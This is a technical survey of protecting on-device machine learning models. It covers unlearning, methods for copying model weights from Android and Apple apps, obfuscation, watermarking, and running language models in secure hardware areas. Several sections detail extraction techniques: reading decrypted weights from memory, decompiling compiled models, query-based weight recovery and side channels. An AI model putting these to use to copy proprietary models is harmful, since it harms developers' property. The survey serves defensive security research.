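People sometimes withdraw consent, or have a legal right to have their data deleted, after a model has learned from it. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen records from the model. The only sure method is to retrain without them, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. A developer can reduce this work by splitting the data into, say, ten parts at the start, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. Deleting a record then requires retraining only the model that learned from it. But each model learns from less data, and phones are poorly suited to running ten models for every answer.

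Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, for example by running training in reverse on the unwanted records. They take much less computation, but it is hard to show that they worked. As Chen and colleagues mention, researchers use membership inference to check whether a model has forgotten something, but a weak attack can miss what the model still remembers. A model can also retain a passage after it stops producing it, as suggested by the articles that ChatGPT produced after fine-tuning.

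A developer can send phones a corrected model, but the old one remains on every device that misses the update and in any copy someone has already made. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its privacy guarantee applies to every copy from the day of release.

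## How are models copied from devices, and what slows it?

The most effective attacks on training data all need the model's weights. Extracting them can take from a minute to weeks of skilled work, depending on how the developer protected the model before releasing the app. A plain model file is the easiest target. If the file is encrypted, an attacker can look for the decrypted weights in memory. If the developer compiled the model into code, an attacker can try to reconstruct it from that code. Even if the weights stay hidden, an attacker can train an imitation on the model's answers.

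### Reading the file

An Android app is a compressed package that anyone can download and unpack. If it contains a model in a standard format, an attacker can open that model with the same free software that developers use.

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, measured how often this works. They scanned about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards for model files and found about 16,500 models, 48.81% of which were readable without further work. Many apps ship the same model. After the researchers removed duplicates, about 3,000 models remained and 33.83% of them were readable, so models shared by many apps tend to be less protected. The readable share rose over the four years they studied.

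The scanner came from *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), which reported that 41% of apps with machine learning left their models unprotected. Nayan and colleagues suggest that protection is rare partly because most available tools work only with one vendor's products. The few research tools focus on TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, but only about 7% of the models the team collected were pure TensorFlow models.

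An attacker who can read a model file may still be unable to use it. They also need to know how to prepare the input and what the output numbers mean, and that information may be only in the app's code.

### Apple's own models

Apple's operating systems contain hundreds of small models that filter text messages, predict battery charging, rank contacts and analyse photographs. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) is a census of these models. The researchers gathered 1,137 artifacts (model files, compiled models and loose weight files) from six system images and two devices. The images covered iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TV, and the devices were a virtual iPhone with Apple's restrictions removed and an old iPhone X. Of these artifacts, 368 exposed weights in plaintext. The researchers also converted 155 compiled models into a form that Apple's public tools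 can load and run.

For compiled models, the count of plaintext weight files depends on a statistical test. A program sampled up to 64 KiB from each file and read the bytes as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Encrypted bytes look random, and random bytes read this way include extremely large values. The program classed a file as plaintext if at least 95% of the sampled values were finite and their spread was below a million. But a run of identical values, such as zeros, also passes, and 43 of the 281 files that passed did so only for this reason. Without them, the count falls to 238 files and the amount of exposed data falls from about 370 MiB to 177 MiB.

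The test may also have missed some readable weights outside the samples, so Agyemang and colleagues call 368 a lower bound. That figure counts some models more than once, because Apple ships many of the same files on several kinds of device. The other 769 artifacts were not necessarily encrypted. The researchers found no encryption in any weight format their program recognised.

The researchers sent Apple three reports, one about a crash when loading one model, one about leaked internal build labels and one about a leaked storage path. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three because the findings did not cross a security boundary. None of the reports concerned plaintext weights, so the response doesn't show what Apple thinks of that finding. The researchers also chose not to report that a 16-byte edit to a weight file changed one model's predictions on the unlocked test device.

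Apple may have little reason to hide many of these models. A competitor gains almost nothing from copying one that predicts when a phone will finish charging. The message filter is more sensitive, because a spammer with a copy can privately try different wordings until one gets through.

### Finding the weights in memory

Encrypting the model file stops an attacker from simply reading it, and it takes little time. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. Apple's Core ML and Samsung's Knox both let app developers encrypt their models.

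The weak point is often the key. If every copy of the app contains the same key, anyone who unpacks the app may find it, as earlier researchers did. In a safer design, the developer's server encrypts the model's key so that only the security hardware in one particular phone can unlock it, and the server can require attestation first. A copied file is then useless on another phone, and the app package contains no key to find. This design requires the developer to run a server and users to have a connection the first time they use the model. Phones without suitable hardware need another arrangement.

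Even with a well-protected key, a device owner with root access can read the decrypted weights from memory while the model runs, unless the computation happens in a secure area. *Mind Your Weight(s)* presents a tool that does this by adding monitoring code to a running app and finding where in memory the app has loaded the decrypted model. Nayan and colleagues report that the tool extracted models even when developers had used three layers of encryption.

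When they tried the tool themselves on ten encrypted models, chosen at random from 27 in formats it supports, they failed to extract a complete, usable copy of any. Some apps blocked the monitoring code, and others wouldn't run the model without a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. Encryption therefore makes it hard to copy models from thousands of apps at once, but someone who wants one bank's model can open an account there.

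Ren, Zuo and colleagues, in *DeMistify* (2024), used protected models without copying their weights. Their tool analyses an app's code to find the functions that pass data to the model and the order in which to call them. It then runs the real app on the attacker's phone, and the app loads and decrypts the model as usual. The tool calls the functions with inputs the attacker chooses and collects the model's answers.

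Researchers narrowed 427,471 popular free apps on Google Play, as of September 2021, to 1,511 with working local models. Their tool obtained correct results from 1,250 of these, or 83%.

| How the app stored its models | Apps tested | Apps whose models the tool could use |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 401 | 274 (68%) |
| Custom format | 1,025 | 940 (92%) |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 (45%) |

A custom format gave no protection because an app can always read its own files. Copying succeeded less often in apps that used encryption, but only 85 apps did. Ren and colleagues examined 50 of the failures across all the apps and mostly attributed them to the limits of their analysis software.

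An attacker who uses this method gets a working service but not the weights. Ren and colleagues suggest that an attacker could run the apps in the cloud and offer their answers for free, at the developer's expense. The apps are now five years old, so the success rate may differ today.

Weights can also leak while the processor uses them. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes a side-channel attack that recovered the exact value of a 32-bit weight from physical measurements of a device as it multiplied the weight by a known input. With 171 measurements, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. But it targeted only the first weight of the first layer, and even a small language model has more than a billion weights.

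### Rebuilding a compiled model

A developer can avoid shipping a separate model file by compiling the model into machine code. Compilers such as TVM and GLOW turn the network's operations into processor instructions and build the weights into the same program. An attacker who unpacks the app then finds no recognisable model. Compiled models often run faster, but the developer has to produce a version for each type of processor and ship new code whenever the model changes.

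*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed how to reverse the process. The system first uses Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering program, to turn the machine code into more readable code. It then identifies what each function does, sometimes from the sizes of the input and output alone. For example, a function that receives a block of 1 × 1,000 × 1 × 1 numbers and returns 1 × 1,000 has only flattened the block. In harder cases, a large language model identifies the operation from the recovered code. The system then runs the program on any valid input and monitors its memory to find how the functions connect and which weights they use.

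The tests covered 96 compiled versions of 12 common networks. For the 88 that did not use quantisation, the system rebuilt nearly identical models, which gave the right results after the system corrected its own errors. Quantisation made this harder because the compiled program stores rounded whole numbers and scaling factors instead of the original weights, so the system had to estimate the weights with a small amount of training data. The copies of the eight quantised models gave the right first answer 72% of the time on average, which makes them poor copies to sell but may be good enough for planning an attack on the original.

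One response is to make the compiled arithmetic harder to read. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for DNN Binaries with MBA Obfuscation* (2026) proposes mixed Boolean-arithmetic (MBA), which replaces simple calculations with complicated equivalents. For whole numbers, x + y equals (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y), where XOR and AND compare the numbers' binary digits. For 5 and 3, this gives 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. This makes it harder to work out what a function does, but the function must still return the right answer, and an attacker can watch its inputs and outputs.

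### Disguises and locks

Obfuscation is meant to make a model file hard to understand or use once an attacker has it. ModelObfuscator, one of the tools that Huang and colleagues review, gives the model's parts meaningless names, moves the weights out of their usual place, and adds layers and connections that don't affect the answer. These changes confuse someone who studies the file, but the tool's developers later showed that an attacker who monitors the running app can get past them, because the app still has to perform the real operations.

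Their next tool, DynaMO, also changes the weights. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 2 and the next multiplies the result by 5. An input of 3 becomes 6, then 30. If the tool changes the weights to 8 and 1.25, the input becomes 24, then still 30. The tool does this to randomly chosen pairs of operations, so an attacker who examines one operation alone gets the wrong weights.

Disguising a model offers limited protection because the disguised version must still give the right answers. An attacker who copies the whole model and its supporting code may be able to run it without finding the original weights. Disguising the model does more to stop someone from fine-tuning it or using its weights to design attacks.

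A lock makes the weights useless without a secret. MMGuard alters a model so that some layers need a key derived from the app's digital signature as an extra input. With the wrong key, the model gives bad answers, so a competitor can't usefully run it in another app. The app also checks the model's hash when it starts, and stops if someone has changed the file. But a tool like DeMistify could avoid the lock entirely, since it uses the genuine app. The code that produces the key and checks the hash also runs on the attacker's phone, where the attacker can study or change it, so some designs keep the secret in a secure area instead.

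The figures below are from Huang and colleagues' review, except for the encryption time, which Nayan and colleagues measured.

| Defence | Effect on the attacker | Cost | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File encryption | Cannot read the stored file | 0.02 seconds to decrypt 1 MB | Find the key, or read the weights from memory |
| ModelObfuscator | Sees a structure with a similarity score of only 0.67 | About 1% slower, about 20% more memory, app 3.2 to 59.8 MB larger | Monitor the running app |
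| DynaMO | Extracts 52.52% of the weights instead of 98.76% | 28.1% more memory | Analyse the paired operations together |
| Generated C or C++ code (CustomDLCoder) | Finds no model file | The app needs new native code | Reverse-engineer the code |
| MMGuard | Needs the app's key for useful answers | Start-up takes 50% to 69% longer, 449 milliseconds on average; worked on 37 of 43 apps | Recover the key, or run the genuine app |

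### Imitating a model that stays hidden

Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs may still be able to calculate a simple model's weights. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds a third number. If the inputs (0, 0) give 1, the third number is 1. If (1, 0) gives 4 and (0, 1) gives 3, the weights are 3 and 2, so three queries reveal the whole model.

In a typical network, units switch on and off as the input changes, which bends the relationship between input and output. An attacker can search for those bends and use them to solve for the weights. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) extends this method to image networks whose structure the attacker doesn't know. The extended method recovered the structure of every network tested, even when the attacker saw only the final label. For one small network that returned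 its raw scores, recovering all the weights took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes of calculation.

An attacker could run 1.5 million carefully chosen queries on their own phone without anyone else seeing them. At a hundredth of a second each, the queries would take about four hours. The same queries from one customer would look suspicious on a company's server. Recovering the exact weights remains impractical for a language model with billions of them.

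An imitation is easier to make. The attacker collects the model's outputs for many inputs and trains a second model to match them. Nayan and colleagues reproduced one such attack and reached 92% to 94% accuracy, but they used the research models that came with it, and the attacker had data similar to the original training data. They also tried the attack on eight models from real apps but couldn't load any of them.

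Ren and colleagues tested a real app. They ran celebrity photographs through a Google component that estimates whether a face is smiling, and trained an imitation on the results. They then altered photographs to fool the imitation and tried them on the original. The imitation only had to be a rough copy for this to work. Querying the component with 24,000 training photographs instead of 3,000 raised the share of altered photographs that fooled it from 11% to 42%.

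Some defences make the model's answers less useful for training a copy. One gives wrong answers when an input looks unlike normal use. Another slightly changes the probabilities the model reports to mislead anyone who trains on them. In Nayan and colleagues' tests, each reduced the protected model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but energy use rose from under 1 joule to about 30 in a test on a desktop computer. An attacker who submits ordinary photographs can look like an honest user, so the app can't treat those inputs as suspicious without also giving honest users wrong answers.

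Developers can also limit the detail in a model's output. An attacker training a copy learns less from a label such as "smiling" than from a probability of 0.87. This only works if the attacker can't read the probability before the app converts it to a label. Ren and colleagues report that 90.3% of the apps they could reuse returned detailed results, such as probabilities and face coordinates. Hiding the weights in a secure area isn't enough to prevent copying if the detailed output returns to the normal environment.

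### Proving that a model was stolen

A watermark helps a developer recognise a stolen model. The developer chooses unusual inputs, called triggers, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a particular wrong answer to each one. If a competitor's model gives the same wrong answers, the developer has evidence of copying.

Suppose a watermark has 20 triggers, each with ten possible answers, and an unrelated model has an independent one-in-ten chance of matching each trigger. The probability that it matches at least 16 is about 3 in ten trillion, and the probability that it matches at least ten is about 7 in a million. A watermark can therefore lose half its triggers and still be strong evidence, provided the developer recorded them before the dispute and checked that unrelated models don't give the same answers.

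This margin matters because thieves often modify the models they steal. Fine-tuning a model changes its weights, and compressing it rounds or removes some of them. Either can erase triggers. A developer can measure how many triggers survive by fine-tuning and compressing a marked copy before release.

*THEMIS* (2025) describes a way to watermark models that are already inside apps and usually can't be trained further. The tool rebuilds the model in an editable form and calculates the changes to the weights directly. Huang and colleagues report that it could watermark the models in 327 of 403 Google Play apps, and that over 80% of the marks worked. When the tool lacked labelled data, accuracy on normal inputs fell by up to 12.76%. They also warn that a thief can disrupt a watermark by converting the model to another format, or by adding code that alters the model's inputs and outputs.

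An imitation may not contain the watermark, because a thief who trains on ordinary questions never sees the triggers. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proposes marking all the answers instead. Tiny manufacturing differences give each chip a unique digital fingerprint, which the system uses to slightly change the model's output scores. An imitation trained on those scores should learn the pattern. If the developer finds the imitation and can query it, they could estimate the fingerprint from its scores and identify the device the thief used by finding the closest match among the registered devices.

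### When is secrecy worth paying for?

*Mind Your Weight(s)* estimates that the damage from one leaked model can reach millions of dollars. The models extracted in the study were mostly commercial products for recognising faces, reading bank cards, detecting malware and checking that a camera sees a live person. A leaked model of that last type could also help criminals fool the check.

The case is weaker for a message summariser, because anyone can download capable small models such as Gemma 4 E2B. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that many public repositories offer models for mobile use. A competitor has no reason to spend more on stealing a model than it would cost to adapt a free one. If the developer also started from a free model, only what fine-tuning added is worth stealing. That may still be valuable if it came from rare data, such as years of labelled medical scans.

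Hiding the weights of a fine-tuned model may not prevent attacks on its behaviour. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that identified the public model behind an app and used it to build a close substitute. Inputs designed to fool the substitute also worked against 38 of 53 real apps. In a review of 71 papers, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about half of the defence papers dealt with model theft, compared with a quarter of the attack papers. About a third of the attack papers were about fooling models with altered inputs, but none of the defence papers addressed this.

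For most small models, encryption with a hardware-held key is worth having because it adds little overhead and stops anyone from copying the file directly. Heavier obfuscation makes sense when a few months' delay has commercial value, such as when the developer replaces the model every quarter. A developer who can't tolerate even one leak shouldn't rely on any of these software measures, because nobody can recall a leaked copy. That developer should keep the model on a server or find a way to run it inside a secure area.

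## Can the whole model run in a secure area of the chip?

A secure area can protect a model's weights while they are in use, which file encryption can't. If the phone decrypts the weights and runs the model inside the secure area, root access to the main operating system doesn't expose them. Researchers have run a language model with eight billion weights this way on phone-like hardware, and it wrote its answers almost as fast as an unprotected one. App developers can't yet do this on ordinary phones, because it requires changes to system software that only manufacturers can make.

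### From encrypted file to finished summary

Suppose a developer wants to protect the weights of a message summariser. Designs vary, but a protected run usually goes like this:

1. The app downloads the encrypted model and keeps it in ordinary storage.
2. The phone starts the secure area and loads the software that will run the model.
3. The secure area sends the developer's server an attestation report, which covers its own software as well as the phone's hardware.
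4. The server checks the report. If the phone passes, the server sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the secure area, so the main operating system can't read it.
5. The secure area decrypts the weights in its own memory. The app passes in the message, the model runs, and only the summary comes out.

The phone doesn't have to repeat the download for every summary. In *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the secure area encrypts the model again with a key that no other software can obtain. The phone stores that copy and uses it the next time the secure area starts.

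These steps protect the weights and the model's intermediate values. They don't hide the message from malware with root access, because the message and the summary pass through the normal environment. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) follows the same steps as far as decryption and explicitly leaves the privacy of the user's input out of its design.

### Which devices should get the key?

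Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, is for organisations such as hospitals and factories that run AI on their own equipment. Its rules for releasing keys also make sense for phones. A server should require both attestation and provenance before it sends a key or weights. Attestation shows that the device is running approved software. Provenance, a record of each component's origin and build process, shows that the model and its supporting files are genuine. The server needs both because an approved secure area could load a poisoned model, and a genuine model could run on a compromised device.

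A device that passes today may not pass next month, so Microsoft recommends treating the release as a renewable lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. A developer could, for example, give each phone a 30-day lease and refuse to renew it until the owner installs a missing security update. However, someone who is offline for five weeks would lose the summariser. Microsoft says disconnected devices need to check themselves locally and should postpone risky operations if their hardware can't provide acceptable evidence. A lease also can't protect weights that a thief has already copied.

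### Why a language model doesn't fit

A model with 3 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 3 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.5 billion bytes, or 1.5 GB. Moon and colleagues report that phones typically reserve 10 to 32 MB of memory for TrustZone's secure world. The weights alone are about 47 to 150 times that size, and the model also needs memory for its software and cached values.

Loading the model in pieces doesn't solve the problem. A typical language model uses nearly all its weights for every word fragment it writes, so the secure area would have to decrypt all 1.5 GB each time. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that decrypting 8 GB took 0.9 seconds on a test board. At that speed, decryption would take about 0.17 seconds per fragment, which limits the model to about six fragments a second, not counting the time for its calculations.

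A manufacturer could permanently reserve 1.5 GB, but on a phone with 8 GB of memory that would take almost a fifth away from other apps. Reserving the memory only while the model runs would leave it free at other times, but this is slow. TrustZone can protect only eight blocks of memory, each of which has to be continuous, so the phone must first move other apps' data out of the way. Wang and colleagues found that this move took up to 4.2 seconds for a model with eight billion 8-bit weights. Decrypting the model, reading the file and starting the software brought the total delay to 11.6 seconds before the model began processing the user's request.

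The secure area also usually has to work without the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), because manufacturers tend to assign it to the normal environment, where the camera and other apps need it. On the test board, the main processor alone took 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 fragments. The NPU was 12.5 times faster, which would reduce this to about 13 seconds. Figures from Mao and colleagues imply that, for models ranging from a small image classifier to GPT-2, running everything inside a secure area without an accelerator takes roughly 20 to 40 times as long as unprotected inference.

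Giving the secure area its own access to the NPU brings the NPU's driver inside it, where any flaw in the driver would be a flaw in the secure area. The driver on the test board has about 60,000 lines of code. Leaving the driver outside is no safer if it can direct the NPU to copy secure memory. Microsoft warns that an unprotected path to an accelerator may let privileged software read or change decrypted weights, even when the main processor's memory is protected.

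### Borrowing memory and the NPU

Wang and colleagues' system, TZ-LLM, reduces the loading delay by taking advantage of the fixed order in which a language model needs its weights. While the model calculates with the first layer's weights, the phone clears memory for later layers, reads their weights from storage and decrypts them. Afterwards, the phone releases the memory starting with the last layer. The remaining weights still form one continuous block, as TrustZone requires, and are the first ones the next request will need.

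The system shares the NPU by splitting its driver in two. The larger part stays in the main operating system and decides when each job runs. A part of about 1,000 lines goes into the secure area and starts the protected jobs. Before each protected job, this smaller part blocks the normal environment from the NPU's controls, waits for any current job to finish, and only then lets the NPU reach the secure memory. If it opened the memory first, a hostile job that was still running could read the weights.

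The researchers tested four models, with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small computer with a Rockchip RK3588 processor and 16 GB of memory. They compared TZ-LLM with unprotected software that also loaded the model from storage for each request. On three sets of realistic tasks, the first fragment of the answer took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to appear with TZ-LLM. In a separate test, the models generated the text after the first fragment 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

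Compared with an unprotected app that avoids the loading delay by keeping its model in memory all the time, TZ-LLM took 8.1% to 21.2% longer to start answering on chat summaries and phone-control tasks. On short chat messages, where the phone has little calculation to do while the model loads, the overhead was 2.5 to 3.7 times. Keeping some of the weights in secure memory between requests shortens the wait. Summarising is one of the better uses for this design because long inputs give the phone time to load the rest of the model.

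TZ-LLM's security argument is based on an analysis of its design rather than on attempts to attack it. Most phones have TrustZone, but the prototype runs on OpenHarmony, an open-source mobile operating system, and modifies its kernel, secure software and NPU driver. An app developer can't install those changes on a customer's phone.

### A virtual machine for the model

A protected virtual machine avoids TrustZone's memory limit by using ordinary memory that the main operating system can no longer read. Android's hypervisor, pKVM, records which program owns each page of memory. The main system can always take a page back, but pKVM wipes it first. Because the virtual machine can run ordinary Linux, it can also use the NPU's existing driver without changes.

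By default, pKVM leaves the NPU under the main operating system's control. ASGARD extends the hypervisor to assign the NPU to one virtual machine at a time. The hypervisor controls which memory the NPU and every other device can reach, and resets the NPU before reassigning it so that no weights remain in it.

Moon and colleagues tested ASGARD with Android 13 on the RK3588S, a close relative of the chip that Wang and colleagues used. Most of the delay came from operations that the NPU doesn't support. Each one interrupts the main processor, and the phone has to leave the virtual machine and enter it again. ASGARD reorders the calculation so that several of these operations run together. For a small text-generating model, this cut exits from the virtual machine from 38 to 20 and the slowdown from 33.9% to 3.3%. Across six models, protected inference ranged from 1.4% faster than unprotected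 inference to 6.1% slower. The faster result came from the reordering, which the unprotected version didn't have.

These results don't yet show that a large language model would run as well. All six models were small, and the virtual machine had 512 MB of memory, a third of what the 3-billion-weight model needs for its weights. The timings also leave out the time spent passing data into and out of the virtual machine.

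Other apps may slow down too, because the hypervisor adds a step whenever the processor has to look up where an app's data is in memory. Wang and colleagues found that this slowed a set of common tasks on their board by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst, and the slowdown lasted as long as the protection was on. TZ-LLM slowed other apps by up to 6.7%, but only while it was processing the prompt.

Some Android phones already support protected virtual machines, but Moon and colleagues note that these currently protect only work done on the main processor. Each new chip also needs its own version of ASGARD's additions. The researchers found that resetting the AI chip in Google's Pixel 6 requires a request to software in TrustZone, which would slow switching.

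### Arm's confidential computing

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), designed for a newer generation of its processors, is a more thorough solution. It adds a separate world for protected virtual machines, called realms. The hardware controls access to memory page by page, so a realm can grow without needing one continuous block. It also encrypts the realm's memory and can produce an attestation report for each realm.

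In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) ran eight models in realms. The largest was TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights and a file of about 1.2 GB. Running a model in a realm took at most 22% more processor instructions than running it in an ordinary virtual machine.

That figure is only a rough guide to speed. CCA hardware didn't exist at the time, so the researchers used Arm's simulator, which counts instructions accurately but doesn't reproduce real memory delays. *GuaranTEE* (2024), an earlier test with a 16 MB image classifier, counted instructions for the same reason. Both tests measured work on the main processor, so they don't show how well a realm would share an NPU. In November 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that mobile devices still lacked hardware for such confidential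 virtual machines.

| Design | Tested on | Models | Measured cost | Availability on phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone with a shared NPU (TZ-LLM) | RK3588 board | Language models, 1.1 to 8 billion weights | First fragment 5.2% to 28.3% later, then 1.3% to 4.9% slower | TrustZone is common, but TZ-LLM is a prototype |
| Protected virtual machine with an NPU (ASGARD) | RK3588S, Android 13 | Small image and text models | From 1.4% faster to 6.1% slower | Some phones have protected virtual machines; the NPU support is a prototype |
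| Arm CCA | Arm's simulator | Eight models, up to 1.1 billion weights | Up to 22% more instructions | No mobile hardware as of November 2025 |

### Bugs inside the boundary

A secure area protects a model only if the software inside it is sound. Abdollahi and colleagues note that attackers have repeatedly exploited serious flaws in TrustZone systems. Adding a language model increases the risk, because it puts a large program that processes messages from strangers in the same secure area as the software that checks the PIN.

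TZ-LLM limits the possible damage by running the model as an ordinary program inside the secure area, without access to other programs' memory. Its small NPU driver has few privileges, and TZ-LLM adds only about 100 lines of code to the secure operating system's original 17,000. A protected virtual machine keeps the model further from the PIN software. But on the older Arm processors that ASGARD targets, TrustZone's privileged software can read all of the normal world's memory, including the virtual machine's, so a flaw in that software could expose the model as well. CCA prevents this because its hardware stops TrustZone and the realms from reading each other's memory.

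### Reading the memory chips

An attacker with the phone in hand may be able to bypass the processor's access rules by reading the memory chips directly. Memory keeps its contents briefly after the power goes off, and longer if it is cold. Cold-boot attacks use that delay to recover data. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so an attacker could read the decrypted weights this way. Android's protected virtual machines don't defend against physical attacks either.

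The main countermeasure is hardware that encrypts everything sent to the memory chips, as CCA does for realms. Manufacturers can't add this hardware with a software update. HybridTEE, a design listed in a review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, instead does its sensitive work in memory on the processor chip and encrypts what it keeps in main memory. But on-chip memory is small, so the device would have to keep moving and decrypting a language model's weights, which would cause the delay calculated earlier.

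### What timing and memory traffic reveal

Even if nobody can read the secure memory, the way the phone uses it can reveal a model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers). *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) explains how this works for image networks. Each layer writes its results to memory and the next layer reads them, so an observer who sees only the addresses can tell where one layer ends and another begins. The processor reads the weights but never changes them, which distinguishes them from the results. The length of each block of memory shows how much data it holds.

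An attacker can then use simple equations to work out the remaining details. Suppose a layer slides a small square of weights across an image, one position at a time and with no added border. If the input is 32 values wide and the output is 28, the square must be 5 values wide, because 32 − 5 + 1 = 28. Encrypting the data doesn't prevent this, since the calculation uses only addresses and sizes.

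Timing can be just as revealing. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kim, O'Brien Weiss and Kundu, who recorded how long each operation took on the Mali G52, a graphics processor for mobile devices. The researchers grouped the operations by duration and used the pattern to identify the model's architecture. They were right 100% of the time when the compiler's optimisation level was fixed, and 97.2% of the time even when the operations' names had been disguised. The study didn't recover weights, so it didn't produce a working copy of any model. It also relied on timing records from the software that ran the models, and a secure area could withhold those records.

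Some information about timing and memory use would still leak. In TZ-LLM, the main operating system can observe how long each protected job keeps the NPU busy and how much memory each block of weights needs. In ASGARD, it can observe every interrupt from the NPU, which shows when the model has reached an unsupported operation. An attacker can use this information to imitate the model more closely. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report an experiment in which information leaked through the processor's cache, above all the size of the model's input images, made model extraction up to 5.8 times more effective.

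Weights are much harder to recover in this way, though it is sometimes possible. Moon and colleagues say attacks on the weights themselves tend to need physical access to the device. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes recovering weights through controlled channels, in which a hostile operating system learns what a secure area is doing by managing the resources that area uses, such as pages of memory. In late 2025, Wang and colleagues knew of no public case of anyone stealing a local language model's weights through a side channel.

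Wang and colleagues suggest hiding a model's architecture by loading dummy weights and running dummy calculations, but they didn't measure the overhead, which could be high. If a model has blocks of 20, 40 and 60 MB, padding them all to 60 MB so they look the same size raises the total from 120 to 180 MB. Making every job take as long as the slowest similarly adds time. Disguising the names of operations adds almost no overhead, but in the Mali study it lowered the attack's accuracy by less than three percentage points. For a developer who fine-tuned a public model such as Gemma, padding probably wastes memory and battery, because anyone can look up the architecture.

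## Can the work be split between the secure area and a fast chip?

The designs that run a large language model fastest in a secure area extend the protection to the phone's neural processing unit, which requires changes that only the manufacturer can make. Researchers have also tried leaving the accelerator unprotected. In these designs, the secure area keeps the secrets and does the light calculations, while the accelerator does the heavy multiplication where an attacker can watch. The results are correct, but the accelerator needs the weights in some form, so they have to be disguised. By September 2026, researchers had broken most of the disguises with low enough overhead to be practical, usually with the help of the public model that the developer had started from.

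### What each side does

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies its input, a row of numbers X, by several large tables of weights, each called W. If the row has 4,096 numbers and the table is 4,096 by 4,096, one product takes about 16.8 million multiplications. The operations between these products, such as rescaling the results, take only thousands of steps and involve few weights or none. The secure area can do those operations itself and send the matrix multiplications to the fast chip.

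Slalom, a 2019 design, used this division to hide the user's input. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes the method. The secure area adds random numbers R to the input X, the accelerator multiplies the sum by the weights W, and the secure area subtracts RW, which it calculated in advance. If X is 5, W is 3 and R is 40, the accelerator receives 45 and returns 135, and the secure area subtracts 120 to get 15. Slalom doesn't hide the developer's weights, because the accelerator needs them for the multiplication. Mao and colleagues report that Slalom took 14 times as long as unprotected inference on ResNet-18, a small image classifier.

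### Hiding only some of the layers

The simplest way to protect weights is to keep a few layers in the secure area and run the others outside it. DarkneTZ (2020) protects the last layers, which turn the features detected by earlier layers into an answer. Other designs protect the first layers, some middle layers, or the largest individual weights.

The exposed layers give an attacker most of the model. If the developer started from a public model, the attacker can replace the hidden layers with that model's layers and train the result on a few examples. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the weights that matter most to a model's decisions aren't always in the first or last layers, so a fixed rule for which layers to protect leaves some of those weights exposed.

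TEESlice separates private from public weights before training. The developer takes a public model, leaves its weights unchanged and trains small added pieces on the private data. Everything the model learns from that data is in the added pieces, which run in the secure area. The accelerator runs the public part, which anyone can download. The secure area still masks the values it sends out, because someone who saw the values before and after a private piece could work out what the piece does.

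The developer has to plan for this before training, and limiting what training can change sometimes lowers accuracy. In tests by Mao and colleagues on images from 100 categories, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 74.7% without protection to 71.5% with TEESlice, while that of AlexNet, an older classifier, rose from 55.6% to 60.1%.

A language model fine-tuned with LoRA already has a similar division between public and added weights. But masking its values as Slalom does would burden a phone, because each mask is safe for only one use and takes a full multiplication to prepare. For a summary of 200 word fragments, the secure area would need 200 masks for every matrix, plus more for the message itself. It could prepare them while the phone was idle, but would do as much multiplication as if it ran the public part itself.

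### The algebra of a disguise

Most later designs avoid retraining by disguising the large matrices of a finished model. The accelerator receives a disguised matrix, O(W), in place of the original matrix W, multiplies the input X by it, and returns X·O(W). The secure area then recovers XW, the result that the original weights would have given.

Recovery has to take much less computation than the multiplication, or there is no reason to use the accelerator. The safest disguise, adding an unrelated random number to every weight, doesn't meet this requirement. If O(W) = W + R, the accelerator returns XW + XR, and the secure area has to subtract XR. Since R is the same size as W and has no pattern, calculating XR takes as long as calculating XW. The secure area can't calculate it in advance either, because XR depends on the user's input.

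Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that seven published schemes rely on just four operations, which take less computation. The table compares how much work recovery takes for one input and a matrix 4,096 wide.

| Disguise | What the accelerator sees | Recovery | Multiplications or divisions | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
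| Dense random mask | W + R | Subtract XR | 16.8 million | None of the seven |
| Permutation | The columns of W in a secret order | Put the results back in order | None | TransLinkGuard |
| Scaling | Each column times a secret number | Divide each result by its number | 4,096 | Soter, TSQP |
| Sparse mask | W with 1% of its entries changed | Subtract the effect of those entries | About 168,000 | Magnitude |
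| Low-rank mask, rank 8 | W + ABᵀ | Subtract (XA)Bᵀ | 65,536 | LoRO |

A low-rank mask changes every weight, but it is the product ABᵀ of two narrow tables, A and B, each 4,096 by 8. The secure area can therefore apply the mask without building the full table. It multiplies X by A to get eight numbers, then multiplies those by Bᵀ. That takes 2 × 4,096 × 8 multiplications, or 1/256 of the number needed to multiply X by the full table.

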